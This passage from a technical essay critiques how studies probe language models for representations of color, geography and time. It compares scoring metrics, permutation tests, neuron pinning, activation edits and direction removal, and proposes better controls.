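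The correlations don't strongly support Abdou and colleagues' conclusion that large language models encode color "markedly better" than simple word statistics. FastText does about as well as the best layer of each transformer, and better than their averages over all layers, which run from 0.14 to 0.19. RoBERTa did reach 0.33 at one layer when given only the color names, but its average over layers was then only 0.02.

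The linear map favors the transformers a little more, but its high scores probably come mostly from the survey. Each chip's vector was the average of the vectors for the names people gave it, weighted by how many people used each name. If half of them called a chip red and half called it orange, its vector lay halfway between the vectors for *red* and *orange*. The regression can learn an average color for each name and place this chip halfway between those two colors, whatever the name vectors contain. Replacing the name vectors with eighteen random ones might therefore give nearly the same scores.

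For color names without a sentence, the correlation of similarities averaged about 0.01 over BERT's layers and 0.02 over RoBERTa's, so the vectors showed almost no sign of color structure. The linear map's selectivity still averaged 0.73 for both models, nearly as high as elsewhere.

Shuffling the colors among the chips can't expose this, because it also breaks the link between the survey and the colors. A better control would shuffle the vectors among the 18 names before averaging them. *Red* might then have the vector for *gray*, but a chip that people called half red and half orange would still lie halfway between two vectors. The drop in the score after this shuffle would show how much the text had contributed.

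## How the choice of score changes the size of the effect

Abdou and colleagues got scores of 0.24 and 0.76 from the same model and the same color words, because one score compared similarities and the other came from a fitted regression. Studies of places and dates use a wider variety of scoring methods, and the same predictions can look very good by one method and very poor by another.

### Six scores for five cities

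The five cities that served earlier to explain $R^2$ (Singapore, Mumbai, Cairo, Madrid and Oslo, at 1, 19, 30, 40 and 60 degrees north) show how this happens. The table scores four sets of invented predictions:

| Predictions | $R^2$ | Error reduction | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Median error | Proximity error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rough (11, 14, 33, 46, 50) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1 | 6° | 0 |
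| All 30° too far north | −1.29 | −0.51 | 1 | 1 | 30° | 0.50 |
| Half the true distance from the mean | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 5.5° | 0.05 |
| Exact, except Oslo 40° too far south | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0° | 0.10 |

Error reduction here is the proportion by which the predictions lower the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) compared with guessing 30 for every city. Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line, whatever its slope and starting point, and rank correlation uses only their order. Both are therefore perfect for a map that is correct except that every city is shifted by the same 30 degrees.

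When Gurnee and Tegmark left one type of artwork, such as books, out of training, the proximity error for Llama-2-70B rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but the rank correlation stayed high. They suspect the probe learned the wrong offset, since songs, films and books are distributed differently across the decades.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" introduced proximity error because a miss of 500 km matters more on the crowded US East Coast than in Siberia. It is the share of other items that the probe places closer to an item's true position than it places the item itself. Rough predictions for five cities can get a perfect 0 with a root-mean-square error of 7 degrees, or about 800 km, if the cities are far enough apart. On a list of thousands of places, errors of that size would raise the proximity error considerably. Proximity errors are therefore hard to compare between datasets.

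The median error doesn't depend on how large the worst misses are, so it is 0 in the last row. $R^2$ squares every miss, so the miss on Oslo alone lowers it from 1 to 0.18.

### Converting between scores

If error reduction is measured from the root-mean-square error of guessing the mean, it converts exactly:

$$R^2 = 1 - (1 - \text{error reduction})^2 .$$

Halving the error gives an error reduction of 0.5 and an $R^2$ of 0.75, as in the third row. Readers who don't know which score is reported could easily mistake these for different results.

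Part of the contrast between early and later studies comes from the choice of score. Liétard and colleagues reported error reductions of 0.36 to 0.56 for transformers with a linear probe and called the models' geographic knowledge limited. Gurnee and Tegmark's $R^2$ of 0.911 for Llama-2-70B corresponds to an error reduction of 0.70. Conversely, the large BERT model's error reduction of 0.555 corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.80. The conversion is rough because Liétard and colleagues used average distances and compared them with shuffled coordinates. Their large cities were also probably easier to locate than Gurnee and Tegmark's places. But the two studies' results are closer than their descriptions, "limited" and "literal world models", suggest.

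With a single probe, the control error was nearly the same for every model on the 3,527 cities, but not on the 249 countries:

| Vectors, linear probe on countries | Error on true coordinates | Error on shuffled coordinates | Error reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word2Vec | 4,379 km | 7,234 km | 0.395 |
| BERT, large | 4,488 km | 8,394 km | 0.465 |
| RoBERTa, large | 4,433 km | 8,125 km | 0.454 |

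Word2Vec has the lowest score even though its predictions are the closest to the true coordinates. The two transformers score higher because their probes did worse on the shuffled coordinates. This is visible only because Liétard and colleagues reported the distances in an appendix.

### A few large misses

For historical figures with an entity vector, Barenholtz reports that Llama-2-7B has an $R^2$ of 0.82 for year of death and a median error of 84 years. The death years have a standard deviation of 482 years, so the root-mean-square error is

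$$482 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.82} \approx 204 \text{ years} .$$

If the errors followed a normal distribution, the median would be about two-thirds of the root-mean-square error of about 204 years, or 138 years. The reported median is 84 years, so most predictions are more accurate than a normal distribution would imply and a minority are far worse. For example, suppose that the errors have a standard deviation of 113 years for nine people in ten and 550 years for the tenth. Together they give the same root-mean-square error and a median of about 84 years. The tenth with the larger errors then produces nearly three-quarters of the squared error, and without it $R^2$ would be about 0.95.

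The choice between the two scores affects one of Barenholtz's main conclusions. He writes that entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates, which is true by $R^2$. But the median error is 2,448 km with entity vectors and 1,192 km with Pythia, so Pythia is about twice as accurate for a typical place. For the $R^2$ values to match, Pythia must also make more very large errors. A plausible cause is that a transformer can mistake a small town for a famous namesake and place it on the wrong continent, whereas an entity vector already belongs to the right town. If so, the transformer's $R^2$ is lowered mainly by the names it fails to recognize, and the median reflects its accuracy on the rest.

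Measuring errors in kilometers instead of degrees also changes how much errors in different places count. Ten degrees of longitude span about 1,110 km at the equator but about 560 km at the latitude of Oslo, yet a ten-degree error counts the same in both places when $R^2$ is computed in degrees.

### Wide targets and convenient test sets

$R^2$ measures squared error relative to the variance of the targets, so the same error gives a higher score when the targets cover a wider range. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe on Llama-2-70B scored 0.835 for historical figures and 0.746 for headlines. If the headlines are spread evenly over 2010 to 2020, their standard deviation is about 3.2 years and the probe's root-mean-square error is about a year and a half, compared with around 180 years for the historical figures. The headlines have the lower score, but their errors are more than 100 times smaller.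 Neither score is misleading by itself, but the two together don't show that the model represents time better for historical figures than for headlines.

The choice of layer can inflate a score too. A study that probes ten layers and reports the one with the best test score partly reports luck. How much depends on the size of the test set, because the standard error of $R^2$ on $n$ independent items is roughly

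$$\frac{2\sqrt{R^2}\,(1 - R^2)}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The standard error of an $R^2$ of 0.7 on 20 test cities is 0.11. If the chance errors in the scores of ten equally good layers were independent, the best score would be about 0.17 too high on average. For an $R^2$ of 0.88 on 6,900 places, it would be about 0.004 too high. Neighboring layers share most of their chance error, which makes the inflation smaller, but neighboring places carry overlapping information, which makes it larger. Gurnee and Tegmark avoided the problem in their main comparison by fixing the layer at 60% of the model's depth. Barenholtz chose layers on a validation set taken from the training items. For the held-out continents and periods, he fixed the layer in advance, because the validation set would have contained places and people from the held-out blocks.

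Leaving out difficult items has a larger effect. Entity vectors score 0.80 on year of death, but only 63% of the historical figures have a vector. If a probe predicted the mean for everyone else, the score over the whole list would be about 0.57, assuming the two groups have the same average year of death.

### Fitting the map before scoring it

Some methods produce a map with an arbitrary orientation, which makes it awkward to score. Suppose four towns form a square, and a method recovers the square at half its size and turned by 90 degrees. The correlation between true and recovered positions is then 0 on both the east–west and north–south axes, and $R^2$ is −0.25, even though the method recovered the shape perfectly.

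*Bidimensional regression* deals with this by finding the shift, rotation and scale that bring one map as close as possible to the other. Carbon, in *BiDimRegression*, traces its use in geography to Tobler in 1965. If $(x, y)$ is a recovered position and $(u, v)$ the true one, the fitted equation is

$$\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} + s \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} + \text{error} .$$

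For the four towns, the resulting correlation is 1. It can never be negative, because the method uses the rotation that fits best. Randomly assigning true positions to $n$ recovered points gives an average squared correlation of $1/(n-1)$. This is 0.25 for five places and 0.02 for fifty, so the inflation matters mostly for small maps. A probe also fits an orientation and a scale, but it does so on training places, so its held-out score isn't inflated this way.

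Researchers can avoid fitting by comparing similarities. Liétard and colleagues calculated the average cosine similarity of cities in the same country and of cities in different countries. The averages were 0.51 and 0.24 for Word2Vec, and 0.77 and 0.65 for the large BERT model, a gap less than half as wide. But BERT's vectors all lie close together, so a gap of 0.12 is large for that model. If distance is defined as one minus the similarity, the average distance between cities in the same country is 64% of the average distance between cities in different countries for Word2Vec, and 66% for the large BERT model.

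With GPT-2, the gap was only 0.01 (0.90 and 0.89), but a linear probe placed cities much better than it did with shuffled coordinates. A representation can therefore have a weak similarity score and still contain a good map in a few directions, which a probe can pick out from the rest.

### Permutation tests on similarities

Researchers often use the *Mantel test* to decide whether two tables of similarities or distances are related. They correlate the entries of the two tables, shuffle the items in one table thousands of times, and count how often a shuffled table gives a correlation at least as strong. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011) shows that the test is unreliable when both variables are spatially autocorrelated.

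One study simulated two unrelated variables, each smooth over a map, and measured both at 50 sites. A test at the 5% level should have reported a relation in 5% of the simulations. With the strongest autocorrelation tried, it reported one in 25 to 40% of them, and in up to 55% when there were 200 sites. The partial Mantel test, which is meant to control for geographic distance, had much the same problem. It gave false positives 27.5% of the time when the study paired real elevations from 196 sites in Cameroon with a simulated, unrelated variable as smooth as the prevalence of a parasitic worm there.

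This happens because shuffling removes any link between the variables, as intended, but also scatters neighboring values across the map. Chance correlations are common between two smooth variables but rare once one is shuffled, so the shuffled correlations cluster too tightly around zero. The method therefore overstates how sure a researcher can be of a relation, but it does not, on average, create a false one, since the average correlation in the simulations was still close to zero.

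Guillot and Rousset consider the simple test suitable for checking whether a single variable has any spatial structure. By the same reasoning, it could show that the similarities between place vectors depend on distance, which hardly anyone disputes. It would be unreliable for testing whether those similarities follow, for example, climate or another model's similarities, because all of these vary smoothly over the map. Guillot and Rousset suggest alternatives that include significance tests adjusted for autocorrelation and, for data on a regular grid, shifting one whole map relative to the other, which keeps neighboring points together.

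### Removing the country names, twice

The choice of comparison also mattered in Barenholtz's deletion test, which he ran in both versions of his paper. He compared the drop in $R^2$ after removing the country-name directions with the drops after other removals, and expressed the difference as

$$z = \frac{\text{drop} - \text{mean drop in the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the drops in the comparison}} .$$

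| | First version | Revised version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 86 cities | 33,500 places of many types |
| $R^2$ for latitude before removal | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Drop after removal | 0.41 | 0.095 |
| Share of the score lost | 58% | 20% |
| Comparison | random directions | directions from 200 matched sets of words |
| $z$ for latitude | 25.9 | 5.9 |
| $z$ for longitude | 10.8 | 2.6 |

Random directions are a weak baseline. Twenty random directions out of 300 hold about 7% of the variance in the place vectors on average, while the 20 directions for country names hold 17%. Removing more of the variance would tend to lower the score more, whatever that variance encoded. In the revised version, removing the matched words lowered the score by 0.032 for latitude and 0.055 for longitude. The longitude drop is more than half of the 0.091 drop from removing the country names.

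But the stricter comparison can't explain why the drop shrank from 0.41 to 0.095, because the drop doesn't depend on what it is compared with. The comparison also didn't become much noisier. The $z$ of 5.9 implies a standard deviation of about 0.011 for the matched sets. In the first version it was around 0.015, if removing random directions lowered $R^2$ as little as Barenholtz's other result suggests (removing 105 of them lowered it by only 0.05).

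The items and the amount of training data probably account for most of the change. With fewer than 86 training cities, a probe can learn only from the strongest signals, which for well-known cities may be the ones they share with their country's name. The new probe has tens of thousands of training places, so it can relearn much of the latitude from weaker signals that remain after the removal. The first version also used cities that Barenholtz had filtered by hand for vocabulary coverage, and it may have fitted probes without an intercept. All of these differences were introduced together, so we can't tell from the two results how much each contributed.

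The revision also changes the conclusion about the vectors. In the first version, removing all six categories of words lowered the score for latitude from 0.71 to 0.27, and Barenholtz concluded that a substantial part of the signal depended on identifiable kinds of vocabulary. In the revised version, most of the signal remains after any one category is removed. Removing the words for compass directions lowered the latitude score by 0.013, compared with 0.007 for matched words, and removing economic terms lowered the score exactly as much as removing matched words did.

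### Ranking texts along an axis

*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* replaces the probe with a few examples, which it calls seeds. For time, it pairs $K$ late texts with $K$ early ones and adds up the differences between their vectors:

$$d = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\text{late}_k - \text{early}_k) .$$

The score of any other text is the cosine of the angle between its vector and $d$. A handful of examples leaves much less room for memorization than a probe with thousands of coefficients. The main measure is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A $\tau$ of 0.87 means 93.5% of pairs are in the right order.

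That was the best result for the State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, and it covers only speeches by Republican presidents. With the same model and three pairs of seeds, $\tau$ was 0.71 for Democratic presidents and 0.79 for all speeches. A second model scored 0.72, 0.80 and 0.59.

Counting the six seed speeches can inflate these scores. A late seed is part of $d$, so it scores high even if the vectors contain nothing about time. With random vectors of 1,536 numbers, late seeds would have a cosine of about 0.41 with the axis and early seeds about −0.41, while the other texts would typically be within 0.03 of zero. If there was one speech a year, the full set has 32 speeches, and counting the seeds would give an average $\tau$ of 0.33 with random vectors. For the 16 speeches of a single party, the average would be 0.58. The study states that it left the seeds out when scoring news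 articles, but doesn't state whether it did so for the speeches.

Even without this problem, coarse grouping could explain much of the order. An axis that put the six presidents in the right sequence but ordered each president's speeches at random would score 0.81 on all 32 speeches, slightly above the reported 0.79. Within a single party, such an axis would score 0.69 for the Republicans and 0.53 for the Democrats, so the within-party results are better evidence of finer ordering, provided the seeds were excluded.

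The study averaged the vectors of each day's news articles from May 2020 to October 2025 and chose seed days in three ways: the first and last days of the period, random days sorted by date, and, as a control, random days arbitrarily labeled "early" and "late". Sorted days gave much higher correlations than arbitrarily labeled ones. This shows that the vectors change with time throughout the period and not just at its ends.

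The arbitrary seeds are a weak control, though. Swapping "early" and "late" reverses the axis and the sign of the correlation, so the average must be near zero however much information about dates the vectors contain. The size of the correlations, ignoring their sign, would be more informative. If even an arbitrary axis often orders the days well in one direction or the other, dates must account for most of the difference between the vectors.

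The researchers also found better ordering over longer periods, which they attribute to daily noise smoothing out. A wider range of dates would have the same effect by itself. If each day's position on the axis is its date plus a random error of 180 days, the Pearson correlation is 0.05 within a month, 0.50 within a year and 0.95 over the whole period. The axis did poorly on dates outside the range of its seeds, and the researchers conclude that it reflects topic drift and not "a universal, abstract 'time' axis". In preliminary tests, some temporal order remained after they masked years, events and people's names.

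For famous places, two pairs of seeds gave a Pearson correlation of 0.80 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Correlation ignores offset and scale, so the corresponding $R^2$ values are at most 0.63 and 0.89, and reaching them requires the right conversion to degrees. To draw a map, the study stretched the scores to fit the true minimum and maximum. It had added some places as extreme points, including the Svalbard seed vault and the Golden Gate Bridge. The study acknowledges that the scaling fixes the extremes, but the map still placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York.

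A further test used only cities and included the country in each name, as in "Manhattan, United States". The scores correlated at 0.93 with the cities' order going east from Tokyo to Manhattan, which the study takes as a possible sign that the model represents longitude as a circle. But this stretch crosses the Pacific, and the country names are enough to tell which side a city is on. If half of the cities lie on each side, a score that only distinguished the two sides would correlate with the cities' order at 0.87.

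## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe that passed every test described so far would place unfamiliar towns accurately, work far from its training places, and order towns correctly within each country. It would still show only that location is available in the activations. The researcher adds the probe from outside the model, which could make all its predictions without any later layer responding to the direction the probe found.

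### Information that a task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that networks encode information even when it can't help with their task. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One training set contained only pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They then trained a probe to tell past from present using each network's sentence vectors. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for the object.

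The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent for one type of network. Guessing would score 50.

| Property | Starting from GloVe vectors: varied / constant in training | Starting from random vectors: varied / constant in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tense | 82.9 / 82.8 | 63.8 / 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 / 78.8 | 68.5 / 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 / 75.5 | 63.9 / 63.8 |

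The probe did almost equally well whether or not the property varied in training. Much of its success came from the GloVe vectors, but even networks that started from random vectors encoded all three properties to some extent.

In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues tested networks on judging whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* into a random half of the strings, but its presence had no connection to the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, although less accurately when the network's vectors were smaller. The researchers conclude that a probe's accuracy can't show which information a model relies on.

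Location helps a language model predict some words, unlike tense, which was useless to these networks. But if the model uses only the separate country features that Gurnee and Tegmark describe, it doesn't use the latitude that a probe computes from them.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, accepted Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejected their interpretation. He argued that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models" and that a model of the world has to support further inferences. Gurnee and Tegmark's plot shows many North American cities in the Atlantic, a mistake he said no competent person would make.

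Marcus also quotes a test that his co-author Ernie Davis proposed. Davis would ask the language model how far a city that the probe puts in the ocean is from a correctly placed city. He would count a mismatch between the answer and the probe's position as evidence that the model isn't using the map, and he would bet "very long odds" on a mismatch.

The misplacement may come from the probe, which makes the test less decisive. Suppose the activations leave it equally likely that a town is in Ohio, at 83 degrees west, or in England, at 1 degree west. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 42 degrees west, in the middle of the Atlantic. The language model could answer the distance question from either candidate location without using the midpoint.

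Philosophers have a more general version of the objection. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that matching structures are easy to find, so activations that match the world represent it only if the system also exploits the match in a way that explains its success. His example is the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active in a certain location. Cells for adjacent places excite each other strongly, and several models of navigation use these links to find the shortest route.

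Williams adds that activations might match geography only because they match patterns in text, and that those text patterns might explain the model's behavior. To show that a model uses its map, researchers therefore need to change the map and see whether the answers change to match.

### Space and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence of use comes from individual neurons. After the attention step, each layer passes the vector $h$ through thousands of neurons. Roughly, each neuron computes a number $a$ from $h$ and adds a multiple of its output weights:

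$$a = f(w_{\text{in}} \cdot h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + a\, w_{\text{out}} .$$

Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. When they projected the activations onto the weights of the closest matches, the results tracked the true locations or dates for every type of item. Neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They call such neurons "very strong evidence" that the model learned these features and uses them, because the neurons received no supervision except next-word prediction.

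The search did use supervision, however, since it compared neurons with a probe trained on the true answers. It also covered many neurons, since Llama-2-7B has 352,256 (32 layers of 11,008). With about 31,000 works in the dataset, a correlation of 0.77 can't be sampling luck, but some neuron might reach it because there are so many.

Suppose the activations vary equally in 100 directions, and release date is an exact linear function of them. A random direction would typically correlate with the date at about 0.1, but the best of 352,256 random directions would reach about 0.45. If the activations varied in only 30 directions, the best would reach about 0.74. The right baseline is therefore the highest correlation from an equally large set of random directions, drawn so that they vary in the same way as the neurons' weights. Gurnee and Tegmark don't report this baseline.

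### Pinning a neuron

To test whether neuron 3610 affects predictions, Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2-7B prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19". They fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values on every token and tracked the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Changing this neuron alone could change the predicted decade for all three works they tested, which were a song, a film and a book. For comparison, they also fixed the activations of nine other neurons in the same layer, numbered 0 to 8, which they describe as random.

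Neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so using the first nine as controls is probably harmless. But with only nine, neuron 3610 would have the largest effect of the ten one time in ten even if it were no different from the others. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes language models, ranks each tested direction against 100 controls, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101.

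Controls also need to match the size of the intervention. Pinning a neuron changes the vector by $(a_{\text{pinned}} - a)\,w_{\text{out}}$, so a neuron with a longer output weight vector $w_{\text{out}}$ causes a larger change at the same pinned value. Gurnee and Tegmark describe no adjustment for this. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which edits the direction that controls a model's output language, scales its random vectors to the same length as the real edit.

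A control step along a random direction can reasonably be matched to the tested step on either length or standard deviations. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 4 along the tested direction and 1 along a random one. A step of two standard deviations along the tested direction is 8 units long. A step of the same length along the random direction is eight standard deviations, a much more unusual change. *Represented but misread* therefore uses two sets of controls, one matched on length and one on standard deviations.

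Testing control directions can make a causal claim much stronger. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) changed Qwen2-7B's activations along a direction learned from whether its answers were correct. The measured effect was 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes of the edit. It was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for a direction at right angles to the learned one, and neither result was significant.

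In the decade test, even a comparison with a perfectly matched random neuron would not rule out the possibility that neuron 3610 changes the probability of certain digits, whatever they stand for. Researchers could check this with prompts in which "19" begins a price or a page number. If pinning the neuron also changed the next digit in those prompts, the effect would not be specific to dates.

### Switching neurons off

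Gurnee and Tegmark also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles about places, songs, films and books. For each neuron, they list the ten contexts where the loss on the next token rose most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so a rise of 2.1 means this probability fell to about an eighth of its previous value.

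| Neuron set to zero | Largest rise in loss | What the ten contexts have in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Space, layer 20, no. 7573 | 2.11 | seven codes for tropical climates, two temperatures and a month |
| Space, layer 20, no. 7423 | 1.97 | "Europe" five times, and other words or years in passages about Europe |
| Time, layer 18, no. 9387 | 2.25 | mostly titles of songs and albums from the early 1990s |
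| Time, layer 19, no. 3610 | 1.08 | mostly titles; only two of the ten tokens complete a year |

The lists fit the claim that these neurons matter for text about places and dates. But one could list the ten worst contexts for any neuron, and Gurnee and Tegmark show no lists for other neurons and give no average effects. A stronger test would compare the average rise in loss on tokens that depend on location with the rise on similar tokens that don't, and repeat this for several hundred control neurons.

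### Region or position, era or date

The two space neurons seem to respond to regions, one to the tropics and the other to Europe. A neuron that was on in the tropics and off elsewhere would correlate with distance from the equator, and setting it to zero would damage the same climate codes. But the lists are also consistent with a graded response to latitude, because if a neuron's activation rises steadily towards the equator, setting it to zero makes the largest change in the tropics.

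Dates have the same problem as the cities on either side of the Pacific. A neuron that only separated the older half of the works from the newer half would correlate with their order at 0.87, compared with 0.77 for neuron 3610. Pinning such a neuron could also change the predicted decade.

The full set of probabilities could distinguish an era neuron from a date neuron. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities to four decades, and a researcher fixes a neuron's activation at a value that makes the work seem newer. If it is an era neuron, this multiplies the odds of both later decades by 9. If it is a date neuron, this multiplies the odds by 3 for each step from one decade to the next.

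| Decade | Before | Era neuron pinned | Date neuron pinned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960s | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1970s | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 1980s | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 1990s | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

Pinning either neuron moves the prediction away from the 1970s. Pinning the era neuron still leaves the 1980s twice as likely as the 1990s, but pinning the date neuron makes the 1990s more likely than the 1980s. Gurnee and Tegmark tracked these probabilities but conclude only that pinning can change the prediction.

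### Editing a city's location

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested for use by editing the location that a probe finds in a city's activation. They used two smaller models, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters and DeBERTa-v2 with 1.5 billion. Starting from an activation $h$, they repeatedly moved it in the direction that most reduced the probe's error $L$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} .$$

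Reversing the sign moves the probe's prediction further from the truth.

They first trained a classifier to predict a city's country from the model's last layer, then edited an earlier layer. Edits towards the city's true location raised the classifier's accuracy, edits away from it lowered it, and random noise made no difference. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the answer.

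This classifier is a second probe, so its response doesn't show that the model uses the location. The edits towards the truth also used the true coordinates, so the researchers put part of the answer into the activation. Random noise is a weak control because it contains none of the answer.

The second experiment used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt gave a city and its district, followed by "is located in the country of", and the researchers edited the city's activation at layer 12 in 80 steps. Edits towards the true location raised accuracy by only 0.0018, or 18 more correct answers per 10,000. Edits away from it lowered accuracy by about 0.50, to nearly zero. On average, the score for the correct country rose by 0.0118 after edits towards the true location and fell by 9.25 after edits away from it.

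Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already performing close to its best. But accuracy must have started at around 0.50, since a drop of 0.50 took it almost to zero. Some errors may be only differences in wording, because only the first token of the country's name counted. Even so, if the model relied on the location the probe reads, correcting that location should have fixed more of the remaining errors.

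The size of the edits may explain the large drop. With a linear probe and squared error, each step changes the error by a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 5%, 80 steps towards the truth leave $0.95^{80}$, or about 2%, of the original error, and the later steps are very small. Steps away from the truth keep growing, and 80 of them multiply the error by $1.05^{80}$, or about 50. A prediction that began 10 degrees off would end about 500 degrees off, outside the range of valid coordinates. Chen and colleagues also used a probe that measures error along the Earth's surface, for which the steps wouldn't grow in this way, but they don't report how far either edit moved the activations.

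An activation that far from normal could disrupt almost any prediction. In experiments on how models represent probability distributions, *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that straight-line edits tend to push predictions away from the intended result. Chen and colleagues report results with random noise only for the country classifier, so it isn't clear whether an equally large random edit would also have reduced GPT-Neo's accuracy to zero.

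Asking which country a city is in also can't show whether the model uses position or country membership, because moving a city towards its true location moves it towards its own country. Sakata and colleagues found that adding and subtracting directions for whole regions could change models' answers too. A more informative edit would stay inside one country. For example, researchers could move Marseille north to Lille's latitude and check whether the model's answers about climate and nearby cities changed while it still placed Marseille in France.

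### Above, below and behind

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied spatial relations between household objects instead of places on a map. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found that linear probes could identify the relation almost perfectly. They then added the direction for one relation to the model's activation and asked the model where the object was. They counted an answer as a success if it contained the words for the added relation.

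| Relation added | Successes out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall success rate was 74%, and Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses its spatial representation to generate answers. They don't report a control with edits of the same size in random directions. But a random edit would hardly produce the word "above" 100 times out of 100, so the edits for the first three relations clearly have a specific effect.

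But the effect may be on the word rather than on the model's representation of how the objects are arranged. The relation appears in the sentence, the probe identifies it, and answers are scored by whether they contain it. A direction that only made "above" more likely would score 100%. A better test would use a question whose answer doesn't contain the relation. For example, after an edit from "above" to "below", a model that represents the arrangement should name a different object when asked which one is higher.

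Tehenan and colleagues also tested whether directions combine as they would in space. After they reduced the activations to a few principal components, the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the vector for "diagonally above and to the right". In the full activations, the similarity was 0.39. Some of this similarity could come from features of the words themselves, since the longer phrase contains both words.

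### Removing a direction and refitting the probe

Researchers can also try to delete the location instead of changing it. They remove the probe's direction from the activations, run the model, and take a drop in performance as a sign that the model needed the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that this method can't support that conclusion, because the information usually remains in the activations after the removal.

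Suppose an activation stores latitude $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read latitude exactly from the second copy. If the model's later layers use the first copy, performance collapses even though latitude is still available. Performance doesn't change if they use the second copy, even though the model depends on latitude.

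Jiang tested this on small networks that tracked quantities such as whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. After he removed the probe's direction, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked. In one network, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988.

He then repeated the removal, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe did better than chance or he had removed 100 of the 128 directions. As a control, he removed the same number of random directions. On two of his three tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%. Repeated removal reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The networks therefore depended on information that had seemed unused when he removed only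 one direction.

Random controls were especially important on the third task, tracking nested brackets. Removing 100 random directions from a transformer reduced its performance by 59%, so most of the 93% drop from the targeted removal could have come simply from deleting so much of the vector.

Jiang's results come from small models and artificial tasks, and the method removes only what a linear probe can detect. But the problem probably applies to geography too. Setting one space neuron to zero almost certainly leaves location available elsewhere in Llama-2's activations, so neither a large effect nor a small one would show whether the model depends on location.

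Repeatedly removing latitude until a probe could no longer read it would also remove most of what distinguishes countries, because latitude varies mostly between them. If the model then failed at questions about places, it might have been relying only on country labels.

Researchers could avoid this by training the probes to predict how far each place lies from its country's average position, and removing only those directions. They would then check that new probes can still identify the country but not the position within it. Next, they would ask the model which of two towns in the same country is further north. If it did much worse than it does after they remove the same number of random directions, but still named the right countries, it would have been using position within the country and not just country membership.
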